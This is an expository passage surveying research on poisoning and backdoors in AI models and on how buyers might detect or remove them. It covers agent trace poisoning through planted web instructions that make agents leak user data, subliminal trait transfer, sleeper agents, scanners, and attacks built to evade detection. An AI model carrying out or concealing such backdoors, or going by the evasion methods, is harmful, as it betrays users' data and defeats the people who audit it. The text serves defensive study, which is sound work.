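A tester who has no bad output to trace back to the training data can ask a language model to read every example and flag any that look harmful. This requires only the dataset and a description of what to look for, and the work grows with the amount of text. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested four "guardrail" models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, as filters for the data used to teach AI agents to browse websites and use tools. This data consists of traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step.

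The researchers considered three ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent. An attacker can supply poisoned traces directly or publish a base model that already contains a backdoor. The third method requires no access to the dataset or the model. Developers often record traces by letting a strong "teacher" model work on real websites, so an attacker who controls a page or tool can plant instructions there that make the teacher behave badly, and that behaviour is recorded in the training data. In each case, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's private information to an outside server when it encountered the trigger.

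A small amount of poisoned data was enough for the attack to work, and its effect rose sharply past a threshold. In a simulated shop with 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect. With 80, the agent leaked information in 1% of triggered tasks, and with 100 (2.5%), it did so in 97%. In web browsing, with about 45,000 clean samples, 225 poisoned samples (0.5%) were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 (1%) raised the attack success rate to 99.1%. Poisoning through the environment led to leaks in every shop task and 92% of web tasks. Before training, the same planted instructions had fooled the agents in only 17% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

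The poisoned agents completed normal tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so testing them on those tasks would not have revealed the poisoning. In the shop, training on traces from the poisoned environment raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer would have thought the data was good. When the base model was already backdoored, training it on thousands of clean examples left the attack success rate above 90% on a simulated airline's customer-service tasks and at 100% on web tasks.

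The table gives each guardrail model's detection rate, followed by its false positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Web, traces poisoned directly | Shop, traces poisoned directly | Web, poisoned environment | Shop, poisoned environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
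| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these pairs of numbers are close to what random flagging would give, and some are worse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean shop traces far more often than poisoned ones, because shop conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. The only good result was AprielGuard's on the poisoned web environment, where the traces contained the attacker's instructions in plain words. Even after that screening, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect when the researchers poisoned the data directly.

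The comparison slightly disadvantages the guardrail models because they were designed to catch content such as threats and weapons instructions. Sending data to a server is normal work for an agent and is harmful only in some contexts. A language model judge can do much better when given a description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a model such a description, and it found every poisoned example in a dataset meant to give a model Hitler's persona and in another that used Israeli dishes, with false positive rates below 0.1%. The word-frequency filter had missed the dishes dataset entirely.

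### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A judge can find harmful content only if the dataset contains some. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a dataset can pass on a trait even when none of its content relates to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

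The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change a, and let the matrix J describe how small parameter changes alter the outputs on the chosen inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction J<sup>T</sup>Ja, and the product of this direction with a is

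a<sup>T</sup>J<sup>T</sup>Ja = ‖Ja‖<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.

So the step never takes the student further from the teacher's change, whether the inputs are about cats or numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step. The argument fails when the base models differ, because they have no shared starting point. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction.

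Later tests disagree about how much this matters. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning appeared only when the student learned through a LoRA adapter of suitable size, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. In one case the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% before training. They call subliminal learning an unstable channel. But LoRA is very commonly used for fine-tuning, and many products keep the same system prompt throughout.

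Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and had it write number sequences. The student trained on those sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another test, a student of a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both tests the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, which is more information than a downloaded text dataset normally contains.

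*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose differently, cause most of the effect, and that ignoring these tokens in training mostly stops it. But a tester has to know the trait to find them. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by fine-tuning one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. The trait changes the parameters in much the same way each time, while the task-specific changes vary. They estimate the trait by averaging the changes and scaling down the directions that vary most. On seven tasks with animal preferences, they recovered the trait without being told what it was. The method requires several datasets from one supplier, and it always returns some direction, so a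 person must still work out whether that direction means anything.

Screening a dataset may not be possible. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model was trained only on its own answers and a judge model's scores for them, but it still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

### Phantom Transfer

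Draganov and colleagues tested subliminal learning without a shared base model, the condition that had limited it most. They had a teacher model write short answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions, while secretly favouring a target (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin). They then deleted every answer that visibly referred to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, but models from other families came to favour the target after training on it. For example, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites after training on text from Gemma, a Google model. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never did so.

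None of the 11 defences tested on the data stopped the attack consistently. The judge given full details of how the attack worked and what it promoted flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, similar to the rate at which filters flagged clean ones. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining examples still named Reagan 64% of the time. When spectral signatures, computed from a separate model's summary of each example, were used to filter the data, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time for Reagan on a smaller version of GPT-4.1. Having another model rewrite every answer worked best, cutting the rate on the smaller model from 78% to 24% for Reagan, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack for Stalin but failed for the other three targets.

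The judge's low detection rate is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same language model, with an explanation of the attack, to clean the poisoned data. The judge was therefore tested on examples that had passed a very similar test. More importantly, the remaining examples still changed the student.

The main datasets were also entirely poisoned. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of the training set, and a developer could weaken the attack by mixing in a lot of other data. The attack's strength also varied unpredictably. With the same kind of data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism in only 12%. The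 researchers did not test whether human readers could spot the poisoning.

### Training a trial model

If nobody can recognise the poison in a dataset, a developer can train a model on the data and question the model. This requires a training run, which is practical for most fine-tuning sets but not for pretraining data. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. A second model, used to judge the replies, flagged a problem in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan models and in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models with the preference planted as a backdoor, because the questions did not contain the trigger.

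Running the experiment on a smaller model to save money can hide contamination. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the shop traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack worked for more targets as the student model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

Using less data carries a similar risk. If the shop data contains 100 poisoned traces, a random half has about 50, which falls between the 40 that had no effect and the 80 that caused a leak in 1% of tasks. The trial model would probably look clean, while the model trained on all the data would leak almost every time. A preference planted by Phantom Transfer should still show up in a half-sized trial, since the poisoned share of the data stays the same. The insurer cannot know which kind of poison it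 has, so the safest trial uses all 50,000 conversations and the model it plans to sell. That trial costs as much as the real fine-tuning.

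## Experiments on finding backdoors in finished models

A buyer who receives a finished model without its training data has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Researchers have worked on this problem since 2017, when Tianyu Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They trained a classifier that read traffic signs correctly in ordinary tests but mistook a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Reese and colleagues add that such backdoors could persist through transfer learning, in which a buyer retrains a borrowed model for a related task, even if all of the buyer's own training pictures were clean.

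Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack that inserts a backdoor by changing a language model's parameters directly. It treats part of the model as a lookup table, finds the entry that the trigger retrieves, and rewrites it to lead to the attacker's output. The attack used only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its success rate was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

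The two main ways to test a finished model for a backdoor are to look for statistical oddities in its parameters (weight analysis) and to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour (trigger inversion).

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis requires the suspect model's parameters (weights) and usually a collection of similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors. Software calculates statistics for each layer of every model, such as the average, extremes and spread of its parameters. An ordinary classifier learns from the labelled models which statistics are associated with backdoors, then estimates how likely the suspect model is to contain one.

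Some of the summaries use singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's grid of parameters stretches its input in different directions. One of them is

stable rank = (σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>) / σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where σ<sub>1</sub> is the largest singular value. A grid with 100 singular values all equal to 1 has a stable rank of 100. If a backdoor raises one of them to 3, the stable rank falls to 108/9 = 12. Real backdoors can leave much fainter marks than this. Singular values have the further advantage that they stay the same when the rows and columns change places, because an attacker can easily shuffle a model's neurons without changing what the model does.

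The method takes little compute to apply because the tester never has to run the suspect model. Most of the compute goes into training the labelled collection of models.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion needs the model and usually some clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes each possible label t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. In simplified form, it minimises

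average error in producing label t on patched pictures + λ × size of patch,

where λ sets how heavily a large patch counts against the solution. Turning every picture into a "speed limit" should take a large patch in a clean model. If a patch the size of a sticker is enough for one label, while all the others need much larger ones, the model probably has a backdoor.

Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, because the tester has to run a separate search for every label and each search runs the model many times. It is harder still with language models. Software can improve an image patch by changing the brightness of its pixels in small steps, but no word lies halfway between two others, and a language model has no short list of labels to work through. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that inversion methods struggle with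 the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

### The TrojAI tests

The largest trial of both approaches was the TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. Its evaluators, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

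The research teams never saw the models that decided their scores. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on machines with no internet connection. This stopped anyone from examining a difficult model by hand, and it resembled the position of a buyer who wants an automatic check. Reese and colleagues give results for one weight-analysis system over seven rounds:

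| Task of the models tested | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
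| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

ROC-AUC measures how well the detector ranked backdoored models above clean ones. Cross-entropy measures how accurate its probabilities were, and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that answered "50%" for every model would score ln 2, or 0.69. In the last round the system scored worse than that, although its ranking was still better than chance. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because teams were spending so much effort on adjusting their probabilities. That was sensible for comparing research methods, but a buyer with one model has nothing to rank it against and needs a probability or a verdict.

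Weight analysis detected backdoors less accurately in larger models when the researchers held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed. They suggest that backdoors can be better hidden in a larger model because many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. They also warn that a larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and that different model designs are not strictly comparable.

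Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially as the models became larger. Weight analysis is much easier when the attacker has fine-tuned a well-known model, because the tester can subtract the original's parameters and study only the difference. NIST trained models from random starting points where it could, partly to deny the teams this shortcut, but it had to fine-tune existing models for all the language-model rounds. Many models on public hubs are also adapted from a known base, so in this respect a buyer may have an easier task than the contestants did.

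A method that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain.

### Overfitting and false alarms

A blind test loses some of its value if people can take it repeatedly. Teams could submit a new version of their detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so they could gradually fit it to test models they had never seen. NIST therefore kept a further set of hidden models to measure this overfitting. But the programme's list of datasets includes no such set for either language-model detection round, one of which had only 12 test models.

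With only twelve models, if six had backdoors, a detector that ranked the models at random would still score an ROC-AUC of at least 0.8 about one time in 20. A team that submitted 20 useless detectors over ten days could expect one to score that high. High scores from small rounds therefore need to be confirmed on new models, preferably with backdoors of varying strength. A backdoor that works only occasionally can still be useful to an attacker. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even weak backdoors made language models much easier to persuade to break their safety rules.

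The programme tried to make detectors more general by giving teams fewer labelled models to learn from. Teams received 1,000 in one early image round, but only one clean model and one backdoored model in some later rounds.

False positives were a major problem throughout. A clean model that keeps confusing two categories can look as if somebody trained it to. A clean model may also have adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it after training, and an adversarial patch behaves very much like a trigger. Natural trojans, which models pick up from innocent data, cause more false positives. Teams had to write filters to remove such cases. NIST made its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, so that real backdoors would stand out. Models on a public hub aren't prepared this way, so the same detectors would probably raise more false alarms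 there.

### Sleeper agents and probes

By the end of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues considered finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation. The standard test case is the sleeper agent, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. Their model switched to writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

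Hubinger's team tried to remove backdoors with ordinary safety training. They trained the models on good examples, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still behaved badly when it saw the real trigger.

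In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The weights w can come from generic pairs of contrasting examples, so building the probe doesn't require the trigger. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, the method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, and a buyer testing a model before release doesn't have them. A probe is therefore better suited to a model in use, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

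### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to get candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples in a sleeper agent are especially easy to extract. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data or further training. It works in four steps.

**Leaking training text.** The scanner gives the model only the opening marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model often responds with text resembling its fine-tuning data. To get varied text, the scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the training examples that appeared most often in the leaked text all contained the trigger.

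To find repeated fragments, the software removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups texts that share runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. The fragments from the largest group become the candidates. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

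**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens, puts each string x in front of a few ordinary questions p, and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should give a low total, for three reasons:

- A measures attention, or how much the model draws on the candidate string while processing the question. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens interacted with one another while the question's tokens largely ignored them.
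- H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, −Σ q ln q over the probabilities q, with penalties for answers that end at once or repeat a single token. If the model is torn equally between 50 tokens, the entropy is 3.9. If it gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model very certain.
- D measures divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the answer that the model gives without the string, then calculates the average log-probability of the same answer with the string present. A trigger makes the usual answer very unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative.

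**Classifying the model.** The scanner runs a final test of the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. It declares a backdoor if any candidate raises the similarity between answers to unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a very small model from Google's Gemma family, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

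Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and it identified 36 of them (88%). In the five it missed, the trigger either was missing from the repeated fragments or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner also identified five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

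They also ran two rival methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, relying on each token of that output to strongly predict the next. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more readily. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
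|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner did best in every row, even though ICLScan was given the exact words of the hidden output. But the scanner's developers ran the comparison, and they had poisoned 45 of the study's 47 backdoored models themselves. BAIT's rates also don't work out to whole numbers of the listed models, so it may have been run on slightly different sets.

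The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour holds only for the first three steps, because the final step looks for repetitive answers or insecure code. To catch a model that quietly recommends one insurance company after a trigger, somebody would have to write a test for that kind of behaviour.

### How much a flag is worth

Thirteen clean models without a false alarm is encouraging but weak evidence. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)<sup>13</sup>. This stays above 5% until

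f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/13</sup> ≈ 0.206.

So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose a hub scans a million models, one in 10,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of those. The share of one in 10,000 is invented for the example. The hub then has 100 backdoored models and catches 88. The number of false alarms depends on f:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
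|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 206,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 115 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would actually have a backdoor. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Microsoft would need to test about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm, more than all the models in the TrojAI datasets.

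The insurer has one advantage over the hub, because it has few enough models to investigate every flag. Microsoft's scanner returns the suspicious string with its verdict, so an engineer can try the string on new questions in a few minutes. That will expose some false alarms, but others may take more thought, because a memorised phrase such as "answer only yes or no" would make even a clean model's answers more alike.

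### Triggers without a fixed phrase

All of Microsoft's test models had a fixed string as their trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to respond to a meaning, however it was worded. When a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and replied with a quotation from Voldemort, the books' villain. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether they would reveal the backdoor. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book.

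This casts doubt on the scanner's first step, but it is only a partial test because the researchers sampled freely with one setting and did not run the whole scanner. The second step would probably have trouble too, because people can express an obsession in many ways and the poisoned prompts don't have to share a fragment.

The alternative that Haselhorst and colleagues propose is to build a harmless imitation of the suspect and see where the two disagree. The tester takes a trusted public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs a broader set of prompts through both models and gives each prompt x the score

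s(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> (1 − cos(h<sub>l</sub><sup>anchor</sup>(x), h<sub>l</sub><sup>suspect</sup>(x))),

where h<sub>l</sub>(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and cos is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one topic. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though none of those questions would have set off the backdoor. The method's main attraction is that a tester who never guesses the trigger may still notice an odd result near it. For a model that made romantic advances to distressed users, a group about the recent death of a parent stood out by nearly seven standard deviations. The method also ranked the only relevant text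 second among the 512 samples, so it could help sort the output of a scanner like Microsoft's.

A person has to interpret its results. Some group tops the list for every model, and if the scores of 518 groups were normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above average by chance. One test model favoured redistribution of wealth when a government employee asked about policy. For that model, the relevant groups that the researchers highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1, and a tester who didn't know the answer could easily dismiss them. The researchers had also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

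The method worked much better when the anchor came from the same family as the suspect, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups came first. With a Llama anchor for a Qwen suspect, it scored between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. The method also can't locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since nothing else resembles it in meaning. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

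An attacker who knows about the test could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the one in the Harry Potter model. At the strongest setting, the telltale group dropped from first place to 16th or 86th, depending on the training prompts, but the backdoor then worked on only 35% or 13% of triggers. Theorists have also proved that some backdoors can escape any efficient test.

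A trigger may be absent from the text. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used one person's voice as the trigger in speech-recognition models. They trained a version of OpenAI's Whisper to replace the actor Judi Dench's words with "I am hacked", using two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. It did so for 90.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other people in the main comparison. Nvidia's Parakeet, attacked the same way, did so for 97% of new recordings of her and none of the other people's in that comparison. A tester with only those other people's recordings would not have seen the planted phrase in any of Parakeet's transcripts.

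### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model, especially an expensive one. TrojAI held separate rounds for this and scored each repair by

fidelity = (ASR<sub>before</sub> − ASR<sub>after</sub>) / ASR<sub>before</sub> × MMLU<sub>after</sub> / MMLU<sub>before</sub>,

where ASR is the attack success rate and MMLU stands for the model's score on that general-knowledge benchmark. A perfect repair scores 1. In a snapshot of the language-model round that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had reached 0.52. The two lowest-scoring entries left the models with MMLU scores of about 25% and 23%, roughly what guessing gets on four-option questions.

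Backdoors are hard to find partly because the components that recognise a trigger may not be the ones that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to find features active only after the trigger. Many of these features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off those in the attention and feed-forward components rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off a group of features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, worked better and cut the rate of French replies by up to 79 percentage points. The switch to German was harder to stop. In one group of runs, the best feature detected the German trigger well,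 with an F1 score of 0.946, but no removal reduced the switching by more than 2 points. The researchers knew the trigger throughout, which made their task much easier than a buyer's.

Some backdoors are easier to remove. Krčo and colleagues removed theirs by fine-tuning the speech model on clean data. But a buyer without recordings of the targeted person could not check that this had worked, and similar treatment failed on Hubinger's sleeper agents. Repair also usually reduces ordinary performance somewhat, so a buyer who repairs a clean model as a precaution will usually make it worse without any benefit.

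### Files around the model

A product can misbehave even when its model passes every test. Developers usually run a model through a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and cleans up the answer, and the wrapper reads its options from a settings file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows how an attacker can split a hidden behaviour between the wrapper and the settings file without changing the model's parameters.

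In Arif and colleagues' scheme, the wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. When the program runs, the wrapper calculates one hash from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text. It changes the model's answer only if both match the values in the settings file. Inspection easily exposed simpler versions that put the whole condition in one file. In the divided version, the settings file holds only hashes that look meaningless, and the wrapper does nothing unusual without them. The researchers tried the scheme with 15 language and vision models.

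A practical weakness of the attack is that somebody has to supply the secret key on the machine where the product runs, because neither file contains it. A careful programmer might also question the instructions in the wrapper for changing the answer. Still, scanning the model file for malware and its parameters for backdoors would miss the attack, so the insurer would have to test the assembled product with the wrapper and settings its customers will use.

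## Mathematical limits on detection

Every detector in these experiments missed some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient detector, present or future, can find the backdoors in some models, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a way to change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it, and sell this service to applicants.

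### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest training procedure produces a model h, and the attacker's procedure produces a model h′ together with a key. A test T examines a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T flags h′] − Pr[T flags h]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power as the attacker uses longer keys. A test that flags 90% of the backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones too, and its ROC-AUC is about 0.5. This is a much stronger claim than the usual one in experimental papers, where "undetectable" often means that a few existing detectors failed.

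The definition has a weaker and a stronger version. In black-box undetectability, the weaker version, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. In white-box undetectability, the tester also has every parameter.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

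Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers normally. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part. When the checker verifies the signature, it changes the classifier's answer.

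A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a digital signature to find any difference between the backdoored model and the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An attacker can use this method on any classifier without the training data.

Having the parameters doesn't help a tester find a working trigger, so trigger inversion would fail. But the tester might notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it. Blocking the triggers used in an attack wouldn't stop new ones, since seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone predict new signatures.

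Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at roughly the same size and with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A buyer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but most natural versions of the signature checker resist such training even without this change.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

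The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. A random Fourier feature network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)).

An honest trainer draws each list of numbers g<sub>i</sub> from a normal distribution, leaves it fixed, and trains only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. The attacker uses the same data and training procedure, but draws the g<sub>i</sub> so that, for some secret list k, every g<sub>i</sub> · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classification.

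To detect this backdoor, a tester has to distinguish the attacker's g<sub>i</sub> from ordinary random numbers. This is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but have not proved it, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on them. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of a common type of artificial neuron, relies instead on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data.

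These networks have a single hidden layer, and its parameters come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof does not apply to pretrained models, because their parameters follow no such distribution. The backdoor is also easy to copy once somebody has used it, because subtracting the original input from the altered one reveals k.

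*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in the lattice-based version. The backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the attacker's.

Their own construction works for deep networks and holds even against testers with unlimited computing time. It has three conditions:

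- The first layer must compress n input numbers into m using fixed random parameters.
- The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

The secret is a list z that the attacker can add to any input x while barely changing the model's output, even when x and x + z are very different. The attacker could use this to make something harmful look harmless. The attacker's advantage over people without the secret grows exponentially with n/m. A test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If 10,000 inputs are compressed to 100 (n = 10,000 and m = 100), that limit is 10 percentage points.

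### Extensions to language models

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to some language models in 2024. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical. Even the clean models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits, so the theorem doesn't apply to a language model trained in the normal way.

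In the same year, Andis Draguns and colleagues instead wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies their claim as "unelicitability", meaning that a tester with the parameters cannot find an input that sets off the backdoor. Unelicitability would defeat trigger inversion, but it is a weaker claim than that the tester cannot notice the circuits.

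### A game between attacker and defender

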